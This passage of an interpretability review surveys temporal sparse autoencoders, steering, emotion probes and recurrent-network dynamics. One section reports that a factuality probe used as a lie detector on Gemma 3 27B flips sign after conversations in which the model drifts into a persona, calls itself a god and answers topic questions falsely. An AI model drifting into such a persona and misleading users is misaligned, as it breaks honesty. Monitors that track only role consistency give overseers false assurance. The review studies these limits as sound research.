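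2. The method subtracts D p_t from x_t.
3. An ordinary sparse encoder describes the remainder as n_t.

The sparsity penalty applies only to n_t, the new information, so only that part has to be independent from token to token. In the French example, the predictable part can represent "French" through all 200 tokens without being penalised.

(The name is confusing. The 2025 version of *Priors in Time* calls the method Temporal Feature Analysis, while *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different one, which reserves part of the dictionary for high-level features and trains them to stay similar between adjacent tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that both methods fix the division between slow and fast in advance, and instead learns a separate timescale for each feature.)

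Lubana and colleagues trained the Temporal SAE and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Their reconstruction errors, relative to the size of the activations, were close:

| Text | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Web text | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

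The comparison slightly favours the Temporal SAE, because its predictable part doesn't have to be sparse. That part uses about 2,000 dictionary entries, which vary together along only 20 to 30 independent directions. It makes up 74% to 80% of the size of the reconstruction but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, compared with about 65% for the new part. So the predictable part mostly captures what the activations have in common, while the differences between tokens come from the new part. Because the predictable part is a dense code that varies in only a few dozen dimensions, it looks more like the changing state in the dynamical account than a list of separate parts.

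To test whether the predictable part follows the structure of a text, Lubana and colleagues used 50 short stories with sudden changes of event, which GPT-5 wrote and labelled. The predictable parts of two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 when the tokens came from the same event, compared with about zero when they came from different events. For the TopK SAE, the averages were 0.13 and 0.02. Ordinary SAEs tended to group tokens by word, for instance putting every "and" together wherever it came in the story.

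The second test used garden-path sentences, which at first mislead the reader. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is a verb. A transformer reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't yet contain the correct interpretation, and a faithful description should leave both interpretations open. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable part, the similarity between verb and subject was almost the same for both kinds of sentence (0.47 and 0.44), and the verb was always closer to the object. In the BatchTopK SAE, this similarity was 0.05 for one kind and 0.44 for the other, so its description depended heavily on a misleading cue.

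Part of this success is built in, because the predictable part is a mixture of earlier activations, and mixtures change slowly. Any running average of past activations would trace a smooth path through a story and be more similar within an event than across events, so it would be a useful comparison. The attention layer can do better than an average by dropping old material when an event ends, but these tests don't measure how much that contributes.

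The results show that ordinary SAEs underrepresent slowly changing information about the context. This is a fault in the tool and doesn't show that a feature changes its meaning. A better dictionary might still consist of features with constant meanings.

### A factuality probe that changes sign

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether representations keep their meaning. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They trained a probe on these activations to separate the true answers from the false ones. Supplying the answers let them examine how the model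 represents an answer it would never give.

They summarise the result in a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

The sum is over the questions q, and φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers the probe classifies as factual. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If they score −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe is systematically wrong, which is different from having lost the information.

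Lampinen and colleagues found that the first version of the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones when the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers. One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore retrained it on questions with and without the exchange, always labelling answers by what is actually true, so that it had to separate true from false answers however the model was expected to respond.

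Even this probe changed sign during two ordinary-looking conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly constant for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and on questions about chakras from 77.8% to zero. (What counts as correct is debatable for a question like "Do you experience qualia?", so the chakras conversation is the cleaner case.)

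The stability of general facts is partly a product of the method, because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to probe by how well it sorted general questions in several settings, including the conversations they were about to analyse. But the conditions came in the same order in every layer where the probe worked at all, so this choice probably doesn't explain the contrast.

Several variations help to identify the cause:

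- Gemma had not written either conversation. The researchers replayed existing scripts as though it had, and a consciousness conversation that they held with Gemma itself gave similar results.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- When the model wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request, the margin changed much less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a moderate one.
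- After an extra exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin recovered partly but stayed below zero.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. These results cover only one family of models, but they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

Steering was also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a different direction, derived from the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model more likely to answer "no". So a steering direction that works in one long conversation may fail in another. These results don't establish whether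 the model uses the factuality probe's direction, because that direction came from a different position in the text.

### What the flip could mean

The same probe still sorted general facts correctly at the end of the conversation. This is evidence against a wholesale change in which the direction stood for truth at the start and something else by the end. Its meaning would have to change for only one topic, which would be odd for a part of a network.

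Another possibility is that the probe may have captured, from the start, some property that usually accompanies truth, such as agreement with what the assistant has already said, rather than factuality itself. The opposite-day control rules out only one such property. Lampinen and colleagues also tried an established method that finds a direction without using the correct answers, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts. This makes it more believable that a direction can look like truth in short contexts without representing it.

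The third explanation is that the direction always means "true according to the role the model is playing". Lampinen and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and it fits the results of their variations best. The margin changes with the speaker in the argument, moves only a little when the model is a storyteller rather than a character, and partly recovers when the model takes the role of its own critic. On this explanation, general facts hold because the roles agree on them. A spiritual guru and a helpful assistant, for example, would give the same answer about sound in a vacuum.

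If this is right, the network's behaviour can still be explained in terms of its parts, but the part the probe measures is less useful. A company that used the probe as a lie detector would learn only whether the model's statement fits its current role. The company would also need to know that role, which depends on the conversation and may drift.

An experiment could separate these interpretations by making truth, the character's beliefs and the character's words differ. Suppose the model plays a medieval doctor who believes that bloodletting cures fevers, and who sometimes lies to a rival:

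| Situation | True answer | What the doctor believes | What the doctor will say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about whether bloodletting cures fevers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lying about whether bloodletting cures fevers | No | Yes | No |
| Lying about whether fire burns skin | Yes | Yes | No |

Each column has a different pattern, so researchers could see which one the probe's scores follow. (They would also need questions with the opposite answers, to rule out a general preference for "yes".) If the scores follow the doctor's beliefs, the role interpretation is correct, and if they follow the doctor's words, the probe detects the expected answer. Researchers could then repeat the test after 20 more turns to check whether the scores follow a different column, which would mean that the direction's meaning had changed.

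### Emotions in a story

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a study by Goodfire, is more encouraging for fixed directions. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reverse when he rescues them.

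In separate runs, the model read the same stories without any questions, and the researchers recorded its activation at the end of each sentence. They trained one linear probe per emotion on 2,500 stories, and the probes predicted the ratings in 500 new ones with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes stayed fixed while the activations moved, as the parts account requires. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes the activations as tracing a wandering path across a curved surface of emotions, so the result is also consistent with the dynamical account.

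The directions also had causal effects, but these overlapped. Steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in a two-dimensional map of the model's ratings, the more steering toward one tended to affect the other (a correlation of 0.65). Adding a probe's direction at a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it, so Bigelow and colleagues had to apply it across seven layers, but a direction obtained by subtracting average activations worked at a single layer. In this model, a person who finds "sadness" in an SAE's dictionary can't assume that changing it will leave everything else unchanged.

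The contrast with the factuality probe is smaller than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's own ratings, whereas Lampinen and colleagues labelled answers by whether they were true. In the chakras conversation, the model's answers and the factuality scores became wrong at the same time, so a probe trained to predict the model's current opinion might have kept working throughout. Both studies are compatible with the model having directions that consistently represent its current opinion but none that consistently represents the facts.

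The stories are also a mild test, because they are short and the probes were trained on sentences from throughout them. A harder test would be to train a probe only on opening sentences and apply it thousands of tokens later.

### Steering that fades over a conversation

If a direction keeps its meaning, adding it at every token should have about the same effect in the tenth turn as in the first. *DIAL* (2026) reports a case where the effect fades. The method trains a small adapter that adjusts a model's activations so that its answers express a given concept. In the test, Gemma-2-9B answered ten unrelated requests in one conversation, with the adapter applied at every token. On a scale from 0 to 2, expression of the concept fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. Without the adapter, the score was about 0.16.

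Harder questions in later turns can't explain the decline, since the same requests scored 0.65 higher on average when the model received them alone. The decline also occurred even though the context contained earlier answers that expressed the concept, which might have reinforced it. The effect of an instruction in the first message faded even faster, from 1.44 to 0.20.

But the adapter computes a new adjustment at each token from the current activation, the instruction and the 16 most recent adjusted activations, rather than adding a fixed direction, and it was trained only on single-turn answers. When the researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests, most of the fading disappeared. A combined score for concept, relevance and fluency then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, whereas the original adapter's score had fallen to 0.75 by the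 tenth. Steering could therefore still produce the concept late in the conversation, but the original adapter had not learned how to do so.

A fixed direction can keep its effect for longer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, derive one vector per concept and add it at a single layer, scaled to the size of each activation. Over 20 turns, the model's expression of the concept stayed near its maximum, and the joint score for concept and fluency was still 80%. Other steering methods drifted in the same test.

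Xenos and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary steering vectors containing more than their concept. Subtracting average activations also picks up any topic or style that the examples happen to share. To remove this, they keep only the components along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. They tested the idea by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

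This suggests a more ordinary reason a direction might seem to change meaning. If a vector mixes "formal tone" with "legal documents", it may work well while the conversation is about contracts and badly once the user asks for a recipe, although neither component has changed. Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced the topic in single-turn tests, so they haven't shown that such mixing causes the decline over many turns.

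Researchers could test whether a concept keeps its direction as the context grows by comparing the retrained DIAL adapter's adjustments in the first and tenth turns for the same concept and request. If the tenth-turn adjustment points the same way but is larger, the direction has survived and needs a larger adjustment when the context is longer. If the two adjustments point in different directions, the model represents the concept differently by the tenth turn, and a fixed dictionary of features would miss it.

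## Whether the dynamics divide into reusable pieces

The parts discussed so far are directions in a network's activations or pieces of its weights. A part could also be a piece of dynamics, such as a line attractor that a network uses whenever it has to keep a running total. If a network produces long behaviour by reusing a few such pieces, the parts account and the dynamical account can be combined. The record of active parts would then show which piece of dynamics was active at each moment, and fixed-point analysis would explain how each piece works.

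The best evidence that dynamics divide into reusable pieces comes from recurrent networks that learn many tasks at once. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single network on 20 short tasks of the kind psychologists use to study memory and decisions. Its units formed clusters, and switching off a cluster harmed only the tasks that shared a particular requirement. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo traced this organization to dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of dynamics, such as a ring of stable states, that each carry out one computation.

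### A ring that stores a direction

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks of 128 or 256 units on 15 of the tasks. At every step the network receives 20 numbers. One is a fixation signal, which in most tasks drops from 1 to 0 when it is time to respond. Four describe two directions on a circle. The other 15 are the rule input, in which the number for the current task is 1 and the rest are 0. The rule input doesn't encode which tasks resemble each other, so the network has to learn that from the tasks themselves.

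Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a task, so each period has its own set of fixed points. The usual objection to fixed-point analysis, that the input keeps changing, therefore doesn't apply.

In the MemoryPro task, the network sees a direction, has to remember it after it disappears, and then has to respond in that direction. A network trained only on this task goes through four periods:

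1. **Context.** The rule input is on and there is no stimulus. The network has one fixed point at the centre of a ring of others, and its state settles at the centre.
2. **Stimulus.** A direction appears, which changes the fixed points. The state leaves the centre and heads for a fixed point whose position depends on the direction. This movement is at right angles to everything the output weights read, so the network does not respond yet.
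3. **Memory.** The stimulus disappears. The inputs are now the same as in the context period, and so are the fixed points. But the state no longer starts at the centre, so it settles on the ring, at a place that depends on the direction it saw.
4. **Response.** The fixation signal drops to 0, and the ring rotates until the output weights can read it.

The ring is approximately a line attractor with its ends joined, so it can hold any direction.

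A simplified version with three coordinates shows how the rotation works. Suppose the ring consists of the points (cos θ, sin θ, 0), where θ is the stored direction, and an output weight reads only the third coordinate. The output is then zero for every θ. If the ring tilts by 30 degrees around the second axis, the third coordinate becomes 0.5 cos θ. The output is now 0.5 for a stored direction of 0 degrees and −0.5 for 180 degrees, although each direction keeps the same place on the ring.

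### Following fixed points from one task to another

The rings in the memory and response periods might be two separate structures. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues used input interpolation, which means gradually changing one period's input into the other's:

u(α) = (1 − α) u_memory + α u_response

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They found a ring every time, and it moved smoothly as α increased, so they count it as a single ring. The alternative is a bifurcation, in which fixed points appear, vanish or change stability as α changes.

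The same method works between tasks. In MemoryAnti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. During the stimulus period, a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The rule input shifted the unstable point, so the same stimulus sent the state to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. Both tasks then used the same ring. A stimulus at 90 degrees in MemoryPro and one at 270 degrees in MemoryAnti therefore lead to the same place on the ring, so the ring stores the planned response rather than the stimulus.

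Networks trained on all 15 tasks shared motifs more widely. Several tasks that required memory of a direction used a common ring. Two others, which required only judging whether a pair of directions fell in the same half of the circle or in opposite halves, used the same two point attractors, one for each category. But tasks did not always share motifs. When the researchers interpolated between a task with a delayed opposite response and one with an immediate matching response, the relevant fixed point jumped instead of moving smoothly. Three tasks had at least one period that resembled nothing in the other tasks.

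Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the sharing reflects the tasks, which consist of overlapping subtasks. A shortage of units doesn't seem to explain it, because it also occurred in networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise. *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* also describes a general tendency to share attractors and reuse dynamics. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), networks trained on many tasks developed a shared two-dimensional sheet of stable states.

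Interpolation is better at showing that two tasks share a motif than that they don't, because a bifurcation on one path between two inputs doesn't rule out a smooth path elsewhere. It also requires judgement about which fixed point to follow. A network can have hundreds, and Driscoll and colleagues usually followed the one closest to the state at the end of a period, but in one comparison they followed the closest unstable one because it seemed more relevant. A separate analysis of a 15-task network, *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), again found a ring-like set of memories in MemoryPro while the fixation signal was near 1. When the signal was 0, the state collapsed toward a single fixed point. This supports the claim that the ring acts as a memory, but not that it persists into the response period.

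### Clusters of units and what happens without them

To connect motifs with units, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. Motifs corresponded to separate clusters of units only when unit activity could not be negative. With tanh, which allows negative values, task periods still formed similar groups, but the groups no longer matched particular units.

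Motifs that might interfere with one another need patterns of activity at right angles, so that their dot product is zero. With negative values allowed, two motifs can share two units by using the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). If no value can be negative, every term in the dot product is zero or more, so the total is zero only if the motifs use different units. Because motifs can share units without interfering when negative values are allowed, failing to find specialised units in a network is poor evidence that its dynamics don't divide.

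The researchers then switched off one cluster at a time in a 128-unit network. Removing a cluster associated with delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points of the stimulus period hardly moved, but the ring no longer rotated properly into a position where the output weights could read it. Removing a cluster associated with opposite responses changed little in MemoryPro. Yang and colleagues had found that such damage was selective, and the fixed points explained why. But the boundaries between clusters were somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions.

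A lesion that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network to add numbers modulo 113. The network represented the numbers as waves of six frequencies. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher because the others compensated, so a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that none of them mattered. But removing four together cut accuracy to 28.3%, and removing all six reduced it to chance.

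### Learning a new task from old motifs

If motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze them and taught them MemoryAnti by training only a new rule input. In a network of 256 units, this means adjusting 256 numbers while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed.

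A more informative comparison varied which tasks the networks had learned before MemoryAnti, which requires reversing a direction and remembering it. Networks that had learned two tasks, one involving the reversal and the other the memory, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14. Networks that had learned two tasks without the reversal were slow and inconsistent. They still reused the memory ring, but had to create the reversal through the new input alone. This is good evidence that the motifs can be separated, because the researchers supplied the memory motif while withholding the reversal.

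They also repeated the experiment with each task held out in turn. Most tasks resembled others in the set and benefited from the earlier training. Of the three with an unusual period, two were harder to learn this way than by training a whole network, and the third was easy either way. The similarity score roughly predicted which tasks would benefit. But the score is based on the network's activity during a task, so calculating it requires a network that can already perform that task.

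### The same layout in thousands of networks

Even if one network reuses its pieces, another network may divide the work differently. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this on three tasks: storing three bits, producing a sine wave, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. They trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty from 30 random starting points, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

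For the three-bit task, each network was represented as a graph with a node for every fixed point. The links were found by starting the network near each fixed point 100 times and counting how often it went to each of the others. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with the eight stable states and connecting saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found earlier.

The shapes of the paths, by contrast, depended strongly on the architecture and activation function. By a standard similarity measure, trained networks with one activation function could be closer to untrained networks than to trained networks with the other function. Someone comparing only activity patterns would have concluded that the networks solved the task differently.

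Comparing the graphs required equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number. They discarded fewer than 10%, too few to overturn the result, but those networks were the most likely to have found a different solution. The agreement was also weaker for the adding task, where the layout varied with the activation function and some architectures spread the running total over many more slow directions than others.

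Other tasks produce more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* likewise reports that networks solved one task with several different internal structures. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* found that harder tasks made the dynamics of different networks more alike but their weights less alike, while larger networks were more alike in both. So on hard tasks, a description of one network's dynamics may apply to another even when a description of its weights doesn't.

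### The same tasks without the usual fixed points

All 2,880 networks for each task came from the same general kind of training, so their agreement could come from the training as much as from the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, separated the two by training networks to avoid the usual solution. They first trained a reference network in the ordinary way, then trained a second one to minimise

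task error + λ × similarity to the reference network

The similarity is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the second network's activity. If the penalty had instead measured how well the reference predicts the second network, adding irrelevant activity to the second network could have reduced the penalty while leaving the usual solution in place. The researchers excluded the activity that drives the output, since it must match in any two networks that solve the task.

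They trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, varying the random starting point and the size of the initial weights. In MemoryPro, these networks always developed the ring, but the first penalised network did not. Its state kept rotating during the memory period, and so did the direction in its activity that encoded the remembered angle. The only fixed points nearby were unstable. In the three-bit task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed points at the eight output states. A second penalised network, which also had to differ from the first, had fixed points there, but they were unstable.

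A memory can persist while the state that holds it keeps changing, if it is stored as a difference between two changing quantities. For example, if two hands turn around a dial at 10 degrees per step, starting at 0 and 70 degrees, then after 20 steps they are at 200 and 270 degrees. The difference is still 70 degrees, even though no position of the hands is a fixed point. Qian and Pehlevan note that their networks resemble a theory of memory based on such differences, though they didn't show that the networks work this way.

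The example also limits what we can conclude from the result. If we describe the dial by the difference between its hands, every difference is a fixed point, and together these points form a ring. So a network may lack the usual fixed points and still contain a piece of dynamics that serves the same function as the ring. Attractors also include cycles that nearby paths converge to, so a network without stable fixed points can still have attractors.

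The alternatives were usually worse than ordinary networks under the conditions used in training, and the three-bit networks made slight but visible errors. The alternatives did better under some harder conditions. The first penalised MemoryPro network clearly outperformed the ordinary ones when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but did much worse when that period was short. So the two kinds of network differ in behaviour as well as internal geometry.

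### Why ordinary training favours fixed points

*KPFlow* (2025) calls the tendency of trained networks to end up with the same few simple structures "dynamic collapse", and investigates how gradient descent, the standard training method, produces it. A more specific explanation comes from Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. They studied a linear network that has to report a number after a delay, and looked for the solution with the lowest total cost:

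cost = activity + λ × size of weights

When λ is large, so that keeping the weights small matters most, the best solution is a single slow direction that holds the number, much like a line attractor. When λ is close to zero, the best solutions keep activity low during the delay and amplify it just in time for the answer. One way to do this is a chain in which each unit passes a growing signal to the next and none stores the number. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds something close to the single slow direction.

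Low activity makes the network sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the network's state during the delay after an input of 1, and let the vector q(t) measure how strongly the final output responds to a small push in each direction at time t. In a linear network, the final output equals the dot product q(t) · x(t), which must be 1 throughout the delay. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if x(t) has length 0.1, q(t) must have length at least 10. A push in the most sensitive direction then changes the final output by at least ten times the push's size.

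The trade-off also appeared in nonlinear networks that had to remember one of two values. With a high enough λ, they stored each value in its own stable fixed point. Below a critical λ, solutions with stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks used precisely timed movements instead.

The usual layout may therefore reflect how networks are usually trained more than it reflects the task. This matters little for explaining an ordinary trained network, because such networks do tend to have that layout. But researchers can't infer that a system contains a ring of fixed points just because it remembers a direction, so they have to check for the ring when they study a brain or a network trained under different pressures.

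### Predicting from the motifs alone

If motifs are real parts, a list of them should be enough to predict the effect of removing one or combining them in a new way. For example, a researcher should be able to predict, before switching off the delayed-response cluster, that the network will still remember the direction but fail to report it. Driscoll and colleagues' results fit this, but the researchers chose their clusters by looking at when the units were active. A stricter test would fix the predictions in advance, including how much performance on each task will drop. It would also remove motifs in combination, since each of Rangamani's six frequencies looked unimportant on its own.

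A second test is to give networks new tasks. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), one network began with a near-continuous map of its position and another with four separate fixed points for remembering landmarks. The strength of such components predicted how well networks later learned different navigation tasks. Yang and colleagues made a network perform a new task without training it on that task, by adding and subtracting the rule inputs of old tasks. Driscoll and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why this works as well as it does, so the result isn't yet a prediction from motifs.

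A list of motifs may also never be enough unless it includes how the motifs connect. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) argues that when recurrent motifs are connected, the connection becomes part of the update rule, so the motifs alone don't determine what the combination can compute. The earlier example of an agent and an environment that each settle down alone but oscillate together shows this problem on a small scale.

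Training penalised networks on several tasks at once, as Qian and Pehlevan suggest, could show whether reuse depends on the usual fixed points. Their own penalised networks each performed a single task. If penalised networks trained on all 15 tasks still shared pieces, lost related tasks together after a lesion and learned MemoryAnti quickly, the division into pieces would extend to networks without the ring. If the sharing disappeared, reuse would appear to be a product of ordinary training, as the ring is.

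Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with a few hundred units. In the nearest test on other kinds of network, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small feedforward networks to compute a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) from the same two numbers. For each rule, they kept only the weights that mattered most. The remaining network could still compute that rule but did worse on the others, and the same was true in a tiny transformer. They could also connect the extracted pieces along new routes to rebuild a composite calculation without retraining. But the pieces were clean only when training included a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Without it, they were large and diffuse and computed their own rules incompletely. These networks also give their answer in a single pass, so the pieces are not dynamics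 in the sense that the ring is.

Other researchers build reusable pieces into the network by design. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) gives a recurrent network a separate component of its weights for each context, and *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) builds a model from modules patterned on dynamical motifs. Such designs can show that reusable pieces are useful, but not that ordinary training produces them.

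Neuroscientists usually have only recordings of brain activity, to which they fit a model of the dynamics. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, warn that such a model can reproduce the recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. For instance, it can attribute to outside input what the circuit does by itself. A simple dynamical model fitted to a language model's activations could have the same problem, but researchers can check it against the original network.

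Nobody seems to have attempted a comparable catalogue of motifs for a large language model. The method would have to change first, because a language model's input has no periods when it stays constant. Driscoll and colleagues caution that tasks with continuously changing input may involve dynamics their analysis doesn't capture well.

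## How one network computes different things in different contexts

In one of the tasks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave to thousands of networks, a context signal indicated which of two noisy inputs to add up and which to ignore. This is the best-studied case of a network computing different things in different contexts, and neuroscientists have studied it in monkeys, rats and artificial networks. It is a hard case for decomposition because the stimulus and an artificial network's weights are the same in both contexts. Something between the stimulus and the decision must differ, and researchers still disagree about what.

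### Judging motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to judge a cloud of moving, coloured dots shown for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the more common colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue. Both monkeys based their answers mainly on the cued property.

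The obvious explanation is that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To look for such a filter, Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, in and around an area that helps select eye movements. They combined the responses of 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons into one population state. As a decision formed, this state moved gradually along one direction, the choice axis. Motion and colour evidence moved it along two other directions.

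Irrelevant evidence reached this area only slightly weakened. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, but it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The directions for motion, colour and choice also stayed about the same in both contexts. Mante and colleagues concluded that neither a filter nor a rotation of the evidence or choice directions could explain the behaviour. (Colour in the second monkey was an exception, since those responses partly resembled what a filter would produce.)

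Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same task and searched for its fixed points. In each context, the network had a line attractor along which it added up the evidence. A brief pulse of motion evidence initially moved the state about equally far along this line whether or not motion was relevant. After the pulse, the network's own dynamics increased the movement if motion was relevant and reversed it if not. They could predict the result from a single direction, which they named the selection vector.

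### How far a pulse moves the decision

A made-up network with two numbers shows what a selection vector is. Let a be the decision and b the activity along a second axis:

a(t+1) = a(t) + c b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t)

When b is zero, a stays wherever it is, so the first axis is a line attractor. A push along the second axis halves at every step, but it adds to the decision as it fades. If b starts at 1, it adds c(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2c in total. A pulse that pushes the state by i = (i₁, i₂) therefore finally moves the decision by i₁ + 2c i₂, which is the dot product of i with

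s = (1, 2c)

This s is the selection vector. If c is 0.5, then s = (1, 1), and a push along the second axis eventually affects the decision as much as a push along the first. If c is 0, then s = (1, 0), and a push along the second axis fades without affecting the decision.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give the general derivation. Let r be the state's displacement from a fixed point on the line, and approximate the dynamics nearby by dr/dt = Mr. Put the eigenvectors of M into the columns of a matrix V, and let e = V⁻¹r. Each entry of e then changes independently of the others:

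eⱼ(t) = eⱼ(0) exp(λⱼt)

The eigenvalue along the line attractor is 0, so e₀ never changes. (An eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in a network that moves in steps.) The other eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the other entries decay to zero. After a pulse i, only e₀ remains, and it equals the top row of V⁻¹ times i. That row is the selection vector s, so the final movement along the line is s·i. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the same kind of dot product to measure how far a word moved their sentiment network along its line.

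To solve the task, a network has to make s·i larger when the evidence is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Let Δ stand for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and let a bar stand for the average of the two. Then

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the identity is exact. The first term comes from a change in input, where the same pulse pushes the deciding network differently in the two contexts. The second comes from a change in the network's recurrent dynamics, which Pagan and colleagues call selection vector modulation.

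Pagan and colleagues also split the change of input, Δi, into two parts. The direct part points along the choice axis and moves the decision immediately. The indirect part is at right angles to that axis and affects the decision only after the recurrent dynamics have carried it onto the axis. Any network that solves the task with the same choice axis in both contexts uses a mixture of direct input change, indirect input change and changed dynamics. They plot each network as a point in a triangle with one pure mechanism at each corner.

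### Three networks with the same behaviour

The two-number network can illustrate each corner. Each pair in the table gives the value for relevant evidence, then the value for irrelevant evidence. The last column gives the decision a at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps after a relevant pulse.

| Network | Selection vector s | Input i | s·i | Mechanism | Decision after a relevant pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
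| A | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1, 0 | Changed dynamics | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| B | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 0 | Indirect input change | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| C | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0 | Direct input change | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In network A the input never changes, so the first term of the identity, s̄·Δi, is zero. The second term is Δs·ī = (0, 1)·(0, 1) = 1. In B and C the dynamics never change, so the whole difference comes from the first term, which is (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 for B and (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1 for C.

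An irrelevant pulse leaves the decision at 0 in all three networks, so they make the same choices. In C, relevance makes a difference as soon as the pulse arrives, while in A and B the difference starts at zero and grows, so the time course distinguishes C from the other two. But A and B follow exactly the same course along the choice axis, so watching the decision form can't distinguish them.

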